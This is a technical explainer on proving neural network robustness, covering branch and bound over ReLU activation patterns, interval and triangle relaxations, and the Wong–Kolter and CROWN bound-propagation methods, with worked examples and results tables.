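# Bound propagation on GPUs for ruling out regions of a neural network's activation space

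## Networks, regions and what it means to rule one out

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Running the network on samples cannot establish this, because even a single photograph has far too many imperceptibly different versions to try. Much of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that they look unchanged, but the network gets them wrong. New attacks have often broken defences that looked strong when they were published. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) gave this as their reason for wanting a proof instead.

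The leading method divides the set of inputs into regions. For each region, it computes a provable lower bound on the network's output, and it rules the region out if that bound is positive. Bound propagation computes these bounds layer by layer and is well suited to GPUs, the parallel processors used to train networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines GPU bound propagation with this kind of search, won the field's yearly contest.

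### The verification question

A ReLU network passes its input $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, to every number that results:

$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\hat z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad \hat z^{(i)} = \max(0, z^{(i)}), \qquad \hat z^{(0)} = x.$$

The last layer, $L$, has no ReLU, and its single output is $f(x)=z^{(L)}$. Training has fixed $W$ and $b$, so only $x$ varies. In the earlier layers, each entry of $z^{(i)}$ is the pre-activation of one neuron. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is positive, in which case it outputs that value unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. $N$ is the number of neurons in the network.

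The input set $\mathcal C$ contains the inputs in question. For images, it is usually every image in which each pixel is within some $\varepsilon$ of the same pixel in a given image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, $\mathcal C$ is then a box in 784 dimensions, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

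A digit classifier has ten outputs, one score per digit, but verification needs a single $f$. The usual choice is a margin, the score of the right digit minus the score of one wrong digit. When $f$ is positive, the right digit scores higher than that wrong digit. There are nine wrong digits, so there are nine such functions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how a few extra layers can compute the smallest of the nine margins, so that one network with one output covers them all.

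The question is then whether $f(x)>0$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal C$. One counterexample, an $x$ in $\mathcal C$ with $f(x)\le 0$, is enough to show that the answer is no, and anyone can check it by running the network. Showing that the answer is yes requires an argument that covers the whole set. VNN-COMP poses this question in instances made up of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

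### Activation patterns

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the structure. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, and let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations. Within any one of them the ReLUs disappear from the formula:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Part of the square | $f$ there | Smallest value |
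|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $x_1+x_2\ge0,\ x_1-x_2\ge0$ | $2.5-2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | $x_1+x_2\ge0,\ x_1-x_2\le0$ | $2.5-x_1-x_2$ | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | $x_1+x_2\le0,\ x_1-x_2\ge0$ | $2.5-x_1+x_2$ | 0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | $x_1+x_2\le0,\ x_1-x_2\le0$ | $2.5$ | 2.5 |

The true minimum is 0.5, which $f$ takes everywhere on the edge $x_1=1$. So the property holds, and a person can prove it by hand by checking four cases.

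In a ReLU network of any size, an input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are active and which are inactive. The pattern determines whether each ReLU copies its input or outputs zero, so for a fixed pattern the whole network is affine (linear plus a constant). *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the inputs sharing one complete pattern always form a convex set, with flat faces where some neuron switches. If we write 1 for active and 0 for inactive, each pattern is a string of $N$ bits, and the activation space is the set of all such strings, $\{0,1\}^N$.

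Checking activation patterns one at a time is feasible for two neurons, but for very few larger networks. One of the MNIST networks that Bunel and colleagues test has 4,804 neurons, which gives $2^{4804}$ strings, or about $10^{1446}$. Many of these correspond to no input. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a typical network with $n$ inputs and $N$ neurons realises on average at most about $N^n/n!$ patterns, regardless of depth. The counts they found on two-dimensional slices of the input space were close to this throughout training. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs and 4,804 neurons, this upper estimate is still about $10^{956}$. A small $\varepsilon$ reduces the number further, but not reliably enough to make enumeration practical.

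A search therefore works with partial assignments, which fix some neurons, say the first as inactive and the third as active, and leave the rest open. The inputs in $\mathcal C$ that agree with those choices form a region, also called a subdomain. If $k$ neurons are fixed, the region covers up to $2^{N-k}$ patterns, and a single proof that $f$ stays positive there rules out all of them.

### The exact formulation

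Optimisation theory has a standard form for problems that mix continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices: the mixed-integer program. Tjeng and colleagues put the verification question into this form with one binary variable $s$ per neuron. Suppose that numbers $l<0<u$ are already known such that the neuron's pre-activation $z$ lies between them for every input in $\mathcal C$. The program minimises $f$ subject to the linear equations of the layers and, for each neuron, to

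$$\hat z \ge z,\qquad \hat z\ge 0,\qquad \hat z\le u\,s,\qquad \hat z\le z-l(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $s=0$, then $\hat z=0$, so the neuron is inactive, and the first constraint requires $z\le 0$. If $s=1$, the first and last constraints together give $\hat z=z$, and the second requires $z\ge 0$. The constraints therefore reproduce ReLU exactly, and the minimum of the program is the true minimum of $f$. In the small example, $l=-2$ and $u=2$ for both neurons.

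The bounds $l$ and $u$ also show which neurons need a binary variable. A neuron with $u\le 0$ is inactive on the whole input set, and one with $l\ge 0$ is active on the whole set, so neither needs one. Only the unstable neurons, those with $l<0<u$, need a binary variable.

No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input meeting given linear conditions on input and output is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found such a method. Their argument uses neurons to compute logical operations. For quantities $q_1,q_2,q_3$ equal to 0 or 1, the expression $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and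 0 otherwise, so it computes a logical "or". Copies of this expression can be combined to turn any formula from 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, into a network that can reach a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closed gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and checking it, but had not shown that a suitable input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which leaves a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable, however many inputs there are, if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because the difficulty lies in choosing the activation pattern.

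### Branch and bound

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised branch and bound in 1960 for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier neural network verifiers, including Reluplex, were special cases of branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of most modern verifiers. With splits on neurons, branch and bound works as follows.

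1. Compute a lower bound on $f$ over the whole input set, with no neuron fixed. If it is positive, the property holds and the work is over. If not, put this region on a list.
2. Take a region off the list, choose one of its unstable neurons, and split the region into a half where that neuron is active and a half where it is inactive.
3. Compute a lower bound on $f$ over each half. This usually means a linear relaxation, which replaces each remaining ReLU by straight lines above and below it.
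4. Evaluate $f$ itself at some point of each half. If the value is zero or less, that point is a counterexample and the search stops.
5. Discard a half if its lower bound is positive; otherwise add it to the list.
6. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty. An empty list means that every part of the input set has a positive lower bound, so the property holds.

The recipe doesn't specify which region to take next, which neuron to split or how to compute the bound. These choices greatly affect the running time but not the answer, as long as the bounds are valid.

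A region is ruled out only when its lower bound is positive. If the lower bound is 0.2, $f$ is at least 0.2 everywhere in the region, so it contains no counterexample. If the lower bound is −0.2, the true minimum might be −0.1 or might be 3, so the region may or may not contain one. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same tree to look for adversarial examples, and there too a negative bound shows only that a region may contain one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small tree in which some negative bounds are false alarms and another is not. The bound for the whole input set is −2.1, but the point that the bounding method offers as a likely violation turns out not to be one when they run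 the network on it. Two splits further down, a region with a bound of −0.3 raises another false alarm, while its neighbour, with a bound of −1.4, contains a real counterexample.

Along any branch, every neuron has a fixed status after at most $N$ splits, and the resulting region is a leaf of the search tree. In a leaf, $f$ is linear and the conditions on the neurons are linear inequalities, so solving a linear program either finds the exact minimum of $f$ or shows that no input satisfies the conditions and the leaf is empty. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

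In practice, verifiers try to end the search far above the leaves. They recompute the pre-activation bounds inside each region, and *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that a neuron needs no split of its own if the new bounds show that it is always active or always inactive there. Good pre-activation bounds can make the search much smaller. Tjeng and colleagues checked an MNIST classifier at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with a commercial mixed-integer solver, which explored an average of 1.91 search-tree nodes per image. When they computed the pre-activation bounds over all possible inputs instead of only those near the image, the average rose to about 650. They used a network trained with a method designed to make it provably robust, so the low figure is no guide to ordinary networks.

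### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. Branch and bound with valid lower bounds is both, at least in exact arithmetic. It discards only regions that contain no counterexamples, and it keeps splitting any region the bounds leave undecided until every ReLU is fixed and only a linear problem remains to be solved. Katz and colleagues prove Reluplex complete in the same way, by splitting every ReLU and solving the resulting linear problems.

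A single lower bound over the whole input set is sound but incomplete, because a negative bound leaves the property undecided. An ordinary adversarial attack can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, but its failure to find one proves nothing. A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every case only if it has unlimited time. Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues remark, it resolves only some cases, just as an incomplete verifier does. This is normal for large networks.

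### Interval bounds, and where they lose

Interval arithmetic gives the sound bound that takes the least computation. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity through the network. For a weighted sum, the lowest value uses each input's lower bound where the weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative; the highest value does the reverse. ReLU is then applied to each of the two values separately.

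In the example, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both lie in $[-2,2]$, so after ReLU both neurons lie in $[0,2]$. The lower bound on $f$ is therefore $2.5-2-2=-1.5$. The true minimum is 0.5, so $f$ is always positive, but this bound is too loose to prove it.

Both pre-activation intervals are correct and as narrow as possible. Tjeng and colleagues note that this always holds in the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. The next step loses precision because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first neuron reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is 1, and the second only when $x_2$ is −1, so interval arithmetic adds two worst cases that cannot occur together. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls this the dependency problem and explains that it is especially severe in deep networks because each layer takes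 the already widened intervals of the previous layer as its input. One remedy is to carry forward formulas in terms of the inputs instead of numbers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) points out that this removes the error completely for a network without ReLUs. The main difficulty is therefore carrying the formulas through the ReLUs.

Even bounds this crude become useful once the search starts to split. If the first neuron is inactive, it contributes 0 and the other contributes at most 2, so the bound is 0.5 and this half is ruled out. If the first neuron is active, the bound is still −1.5, so the search splits that half on the second neuron. The inactive side again has a bound of 0.5 and is ruled out. In the remaining region, where both neurons are active, intervals still give −1.5. But this region is a leaf, where $f$ equals $2.5-2x_1$ and cannot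 fall below 0.5, so the property is proved after two splits.

### Splitting neurons or splitting inputs

A search can also divide the input set directly, by cutting the range of one input in half. This works in the example, but it needs eight regions where neuron splitting needed three. Over a strip that spans all values of $x_1$ but only a width $w$ of $x_2$, the interval bound is $0.5-w$, so the strips must be narrower than 0.5. Repeated halving of $[-1,1]$ first meets this condition at a width of 0.25, which gives eight strips.

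When a network has few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting neurons. Bunel and colleagues tried both on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons and come from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their best method split inputs, each time choosing the one expected to improve the bound most. It settled 98.4 per cent of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits neurons, settled 79.3 per cent within two hours. Most of that gap came from better bounds and a better choice of split, since plain input splitting and plain neuron splitting performed about equally. Input splitting is still used for networks that control physical systems, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes both splitting the longest side and choosing the split expected to improve the bound most.

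Input splitting is poorly suited to images. Halving every pixel's range once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes, while halving a single pixel's range leaves the other 783 as free as before, so the bound hardly moves. Fixing a neuron removes one of the nonlinearities that made the bound loose, and a neuron in a later layer may combine information from hundreds of pixels. On the MNIST networks, the input-splitting method fell far behind, and the best method overall split neurons, ranking them by a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the bound. The number of inputs is not the only factor, however, since input splitting came last on synthetic networks that had only 5 to 25 inputs but were built so that neurons within a layer were strongly correlated.

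The second obstacle in the same experiments was the time needed to solve linear programs. One of the neuron-splitting methods used a linear-programming solver to recompute the tightest available bounds for every region. On the MNIST networks, it settled no properties within 100 seconds, not even the easy ones. On the network with 4,804 neurons, each linear program took more than two seconds, so the solver could finish fewer than 1,800 in an hour. Bunel and colleagues identified these linear programs as the main bottleneck and suggested that GPUs might compute tight bounds faster.

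## How Wong–Kolter and CROWN bound an output over a region

Two groups found ways to compute a useful lower bound over a region without running a linear-programming solver. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) derived its method from the theory of linear programs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which builds the bound by substituting one inequality into another. The two calculations are nearly the same. Both work back from the output to the input, and the main operation at each layer is a matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast.

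### Straight lines around a ReLU

Both methods need lower and upper bounds, $l$ and $u$, on the pre-activation $z$ of every neuron over the region. A neuron that is inactive throughout ($u\le 0$) outputs $\hat z=0$, and one that is active throughout ($l\ge 0$) outputs $\hat z=z$. These outputs are already linear in $z$, so they introduce no looseness. All the looseness comes from the unstable neurons, where $l<0<u$ and the graph of $\hat z$ against $z$ bends at zero.

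An unstable neuron satisfies three linear inequalities:

$$\hat z\ge 0,\qquad \hat z\ge z,\qquad \hat z\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The third is the straight line through the two ends of the graph, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The three enclose a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, hence the name "triangle relaxation". The mixed-integer program of the previous section gives the same three inequalities if its binary variable $s$ is allowed to take any value from 0 to 1 and is then eliminated. Wong and Kolter credit Rüdiger Ehlers with using the triangle a year earlier, inside an exact solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. A relaxation that treats several neurons together can be tighter.

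The triangle's area is $|l|u/2$, so tighter pre-activation bounds shrink the triangles of neurons that remain unstable. They also leave fewer neurons unstable.

Putting a triangle in place of every unstable ReLU turns the verification question into a linear program, whose minimum is a valid lower bound on $f$. But the program has a variable for every neuron, and there is one program for each image and each wrong class. Wong and Kolter judged this intractable with ordinary solvers. The way round it is to keep only one line on each side of the ReLU:

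$$\alpha z\ \le\ \hat z\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The lower line is valid for any such $\alpha$ because $\alpha z$ is at most 0 where $z$ is negative and at most $z$ where $z$ is positive. Setting $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ gives one of the triangle's two lower sides, and the values in between give lines through the corner at the origin. Verifiers still use these lines. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies verification to networks that encode data for noisy channels, uses the same upper line and free lower slope.

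### From the output back to the input

The procedure that combines these lines is back-substitution. It starts with the output written in terms of the last layer and rewrites it one layer further back at each step, until only the input $x$ is left. Suppose it has reached the pre-activations of layer $i$, with some vector of coefficients $a$ and some constant $d$:

$$f(x)\ \ge\ a^{\top}z^{(i)}+d.$$

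At the output layer this holds with $a=1$ and $d=0$. The first half of each step inserts the layer's own formula, $z^{(i)}=W^{(i)}\hat z^{(i-1)}+b^{(i)}$, and loses nothing:

$$a^{\top}z^{(i)}+d \;=\; c^{\top}\hat z^{(i-1)}+d',\qquad c=W^{(i)\top}a,\qquad d'=d+a^{\top}b^{(i)}.$$

The second half removes the ReLUs of layer $i-1$, and here the sign of each coefficient matters. If $f$ contains the term $3\hat z_j$, the worst case is a small $\hat z_j$, so the lower line gives the valid bound. If it contains $-3\hat z_j$, the worst case is a large $\hat z_j$, so the upper line does. For an unstable neuron,

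$$c_j\hat z_j\ \ge\ \begin{cases} c_j\,\alpha_j z_j & \text{if } c_j\ge 0,\\[4pt] c_j\,\dfrac{u_j(z_j-l_j)}{u_j-l_j} & \text{if } c_j<0.\end{cases}$$

An active neuron contributes $c_jz_j$ and an inactive one contributes nothing. The result is again a linear expression in pre-activations, this time those of layer $i-1$, and the step repeats. At the input it has become

$$f(x)\ \ge\ c^{\top}x+d\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in the region.}$$

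The last task is to minimise this over the input set, which needs no search. If each input $x_k$ may differ from a given value $x_{0,k}$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the minimum has every input with a positive coefficient at the bottom of its range and every input with a negative coefficient at the top. The bound is therefore

$$c^{\top}x_0-\varepsilon\,\|c\|_1+d,$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the input set is instead a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in ordinary Euclidean distance, the Euclidean length of $c$ takes the place of $\|c\|_1$. *Closing the Loop* names the general rule behind both, Hölder's inequality.

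Every step either rewrites the expression exactly or replaces it with something no larger, so the final number is a valid lower bound for any choice of the $\alpha$'s. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver would with the same two lines per neuron. The bound can therefore be looser than the triangle program's only because each neuron has one lower line instead of the triangle's two lower sides.

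The two-neuron network of the previous section shows the gain over intervals. There $f=2.5-\hat z_1-\hat z_2$, with $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$, and $l=-2$ and $u=2$ for both neurons. Both coefficients are $-1$, so both neurons take the upper line, which is $z/2+1$:

$$f\ \ge\ 2.5-\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\Big)-\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\Big)\ =\ 0.5-x_1 .$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which can't happen in interval arithmetic. Over the square, $0.5-x_1$ is lowest at $x_1=1$, which gives a lower bound of $-0.5$. This is tighter than the interval bound of $-1.5$ but still negative, so it doesn't prove the property, even though the true minimum is 0.5.

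The gap of 1.0 arises because the upper line allows each neuron to output 1.5 at $x_1=1,\ x_2=0$, where both pre-activations are 1 and both neurons output 1. Changing $\alpha$ would not help, because the calculation doesn't use the lower lines. The linear program with full triangles also has a minimum of $-0.5$. A tighter bound requires a split or some way of treating the two neurons together.

The triangle relaxation's advantage over interval arithmetic can be far larger in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter drew random weights for a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. Over a small box of inputs, the first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Interval arithmetic placed it between −11.68 and 13.47, while the triangle relaxation followed the true range closely. With a larger box, more neurons became unstable and the relaxation became much looser.

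### Bounds for the layers in between

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, which the same procedure computes. It bounds a neuron in layer $i$ by treating the neuron's pre-activation as the network's output and substituting back from there. This gives the lower bound, and a second pass with the signs reversed gives the upper bound. The procedure must go through the layers in order, starting with the first, where interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges. These ranges determine the first layer's lines, which are enough to bound the second layer, and so on up to $f$.

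Errors in early bounds carry forward to later layers. Suppose $f$ in the example were the pre-activation of a neuron in a further layer instead of the output. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron would always be active. But its computed lower bound is $-0.5$, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and relax its ReLU, even though the ReLU is actually linear over the region.

Computing the intermediate bounds takes most of the time. The backward passes for all the neurons in a layer can run together if they start from an identity matrix with one row per neuron. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, going back from layer $k$ takes time proportional to $kn^3$, and Zhang and colleagues sum this over the layers to get a total proportional to $m^2n^3$. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the time by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. This growth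 is polynomial, whereas exact solvers can take exponential time.

Back-substitution also takes much more work than ordinary backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in training, even though the two look alike. The main reason, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), is that backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, which is small, while back-substitution has to start from every layer. An intermediate convolutional layer can have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one. Salman and colleagues note that this can mean millions of separate bounding problems in practical networks. Wong and Kolter's version carries one vector for each input dimension and one for each unstable neuron, which they call "admittedly the poorest-scaling aspect of our approach".

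### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter derived this procedure from the linear program with full triangles. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem made from the same numbers. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints has a value no greater than the minimum of the original problem. A verifier that needs only a valid lower bound can therefore compute the value of any such solution, without solving either problem.

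They found that the admissible solutions have the layered structure of a neural network. Choose an $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, and a single backward pass through the transposed weights determines everything else. With $\nu$ for the dual variables and this section's numbering of layers, the "dual network" is

$$\nu^{(L)}=-1,\qquad \hat\nu^{(i-1)}=W^{(i)\top}\nu^{(i)},$$

$$\nu_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{inactive},\\ \hat\nu_j & \text{active},\\ \dfrac{u_j}{u_j-l_j}\,\hat\nu_j & \text{unstable, } \hat\nu_j\ge 0,\\[6pt] \alpha_j\,\hat\nu_j & \text{unstable, } \hat\nu_j<0,\end{cases}$$

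and the bound is the value

$$J=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\nu^{(i)\top}b^{(i)}-x_0^{\top}\hat\nu^{(0)}-\varepsilon\,\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1+\sum_{\text{unstable } j} l_j\max(0,\nu_j).$$

This is back-substitution with the signs reversed. The dual variables $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$ are the coefficients $a$ and $c$ multiplied by $-1$, so a positive $\hat\nu_j$ corresponds to a negative $c_j$, and both methods then use the slope of the upper line. The final sum collects the constant terms of the upper lines. In the running example, $\hat\nu=(1,1)$ at the two neurons, which becomes $\nu=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and then $\hat\nu^{(0)}=(1,0)$ at the inputs. The value is $2.5-1-1-1=-0.5$, as before.

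Because the numbers match term by term, the two methods give identical bounds whenever they use the same slopes, $l$ and $u$. Salman and colleagues place both methods in one framework and prove that, under mild conditions, the best dual solution has the same value as the relaxed problem, so neither method is inherently tighter.

The theorem leaves every $\alpha_j$ free, but Wong and Kolter fixed them all at $u_j/(u_j-l_j)$, the slope of the upper line. The two lines around each unstable neuron are then parallel. $\hat\nu_j$ is multiplied by the same number whatever its sign, so the whole backward pass becomes a product of matrices. One pass gives the coefficients for both the lower and the upper bound of a neuron. The fit is looser, however, because the parallelogram between the two lines has area $|l|u$, twice that of the triangle.

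### Training a network to suit the bound

Wong and Kolter mainly wanted to train networks that come with a guarantee. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training images. Wong and Kolter instead reduced an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the box around each image. To get this limit, they computed $J$ for the margin over each wrong class and put those worst-case margins into the usual loss formula. Every part of this calculation is differentiable, including the intermediate bounds, so gradient descent can reduce the limit. Some runs failed to converge at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which they fixed by starting at 0.05 and raising $\varepsilon$ in even steps over the first half of training.

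Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), smartphone sensor readings of human activity (HAR) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The three image tasks used a small convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and HAR used a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. The table gives the error on unaltered test data, the error under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows gradients inside the box, and the provable limit. This limit is the share of test examples without a certificate, and no attack within $\varepsilon$ can push the error above it.

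| Data | $\varepsilon$ | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Provable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | with the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | with the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | with the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
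| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | with the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the text of the paper gives a slightly higher limit, 42.09%.)

On MNIST, the proven error bound of 5.82 per cent was a large improvement on the only comparable guarantee at the time, a bound of 35 per cent from a method limited to two-layer networks. It was also close to the 4.11 per cent error that PGD attacks achieved. The robust networks were less accurate on ordinary inputs, and on Fashion-MNIST the test error more than doubled.

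The rows for ordinary training matter more for verification. The bound certified none of the test images on any of the three image tasks, although roughly a sixth to a fifth of them survived PGD. Most of the success therefore came from training the network to suit the bound. After robust training on MNIST, few neurons in any layer were unstable, and about 90 per cent of third-layer neurons were always inactive. Wong and Kolter also solved the full linear program exactly for comparison. Their quick bound was extremely close to the exact solution on the robustly trained network, but much less close on ordinary and random networks. On HAR, they trained networks for values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 1, and the provable limit on the error was never more than 0.6 percentage points above the error under a simple gradient attack.

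The same calculation gives each image a certified distance, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the proof succeeds. For correctly classified MNIST images, this distance was around 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.1 after robust training. The calculation can also flag possible adversarial inputs, using the predicted class in place of the true one. At a chosen $\varepsilon$, the proof always fails for an adversarial image made by changing a correctly classified image by at most $\varepsilon$. The test therefore flags every such image, but it also flags some harmless ones.

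Wong and Kolter ran these experiments on one Titan X GPU. Training the MNIST network for 100 passes through the data took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. They considered the method infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, without further shortcuts.

### How CROWN chooses the lower slope

CROWN drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Its theorem holds for any valid pair of lines around each neuron, so it can set the lower slope of each unstable ReLU separately. It uses $\alpha=1$ if $u\ge|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise.

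The rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is $\alpha l^2/2$ to the left of zero and $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$ to the right. The total is linear in $\alpha$, so it is smallest at $\alpha=1$ when $u>|l|$ and at $\alpha=0$ when $u<|l|$. For a neuron with $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the area is 0.5 with $\alpha=1$, 1.5 with Wong and Kolter's slope of 0.75, and 4.5 with $\alpha=0$.

A smaller area at one neuron doesn't guarantee a better bound on the output. The running example shows this when the aim is an upper bound on $f$. The coefficients are negative, so an upper bound uses the lower lines:

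$$f\ \le\ 2.5-\alpha(x_1+x_2)-\alpha(x_1-x_2)\ =\ 2.5-2\alpha x_1 .$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the relaxation has the same area for every $\alpha$, and CROWN's rule sets $\alpha=1$. This gives an upper bound of 4.5. Wong and Kolter's slope of one half gives 3.5, and $\alpha=0$ gives 2.5, which is the true maximum. Interval arithmetic also gives 2.5, so its bound is tighter here than those of CROWN and Wong–Kolter.

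Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that whether a proof succeeds depends on the error at the one input where the margin is smallest, and that a relaxation with the smallest average error may fit poorly there. Later verifiers therefore tune the $\alpha$'s to each question.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method from program analysis, which works out what a computer program can do without running it. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), they used their system, DeepPoly, to prove robustness to rotations of an image as well as to small changes in its pixels. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), DeepPoly stores for each neuron two numbers, $l$ and $u$, and two linear expressions in other neurons that bound it from below and above.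 It computes the numbers by back-substitution through those expressions. Salman and colleagues group DeepPoly with CROWN as the two methods that let the lower line's slope differ from the upper line's.

### What CROWN certified in 2018

The CROWN paper reports certified distances. The certified distance for an image and a chosen wrong class is the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the bound still proves that the right class scores higher. Finding it takes a search that recomputes every $l$ and $u$ for each $\varepsilon$ tried. The main baseline was Fast-Lin, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which uses parallel lines as Wong and Kolter do. The other methods compared were Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the output can change with the input, Reluplex, the exact solver, and a version of Wong and Kolter's program with the linear programs for all neurons solved in full. The last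 two were orders of magnitude slower and finished only on small networks.

The table shows results for fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each distance is the largest change to any pixel, averaged over up to 100 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. The last column gives the average change that an actual attack needed, so the true distance lies between it and the CROWN column.

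| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 8.8% | 0.18 s | 0.17 s | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21.1% | 1.5 s | 3.6 s | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 24.7% | 19.6 s | 36.7 s | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26.1% | 9.0 s | 16.7 s | 0.022 |

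Fast-Lip did much worse on the deeper networks, with a bound of only 0.00008 on the seven-layer one. The advantage of choosing the slope grew with depth, reaching 28 per cent on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with over 10,000 neurons. Computing a bound for that network took about a minute. On the larger networks, CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, because Fast-Lin's parallel lines let it use one set of coefficients for both the lower and upper bounds, while CROWN needs two.

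All the times are for a single processor thread, a limit the researchers set to keep the comparison fair. They pointed out that most of the work consists of matrix operations that parallelise automatically, so the times are a poor guide to how fast the methods could run on a GPU.

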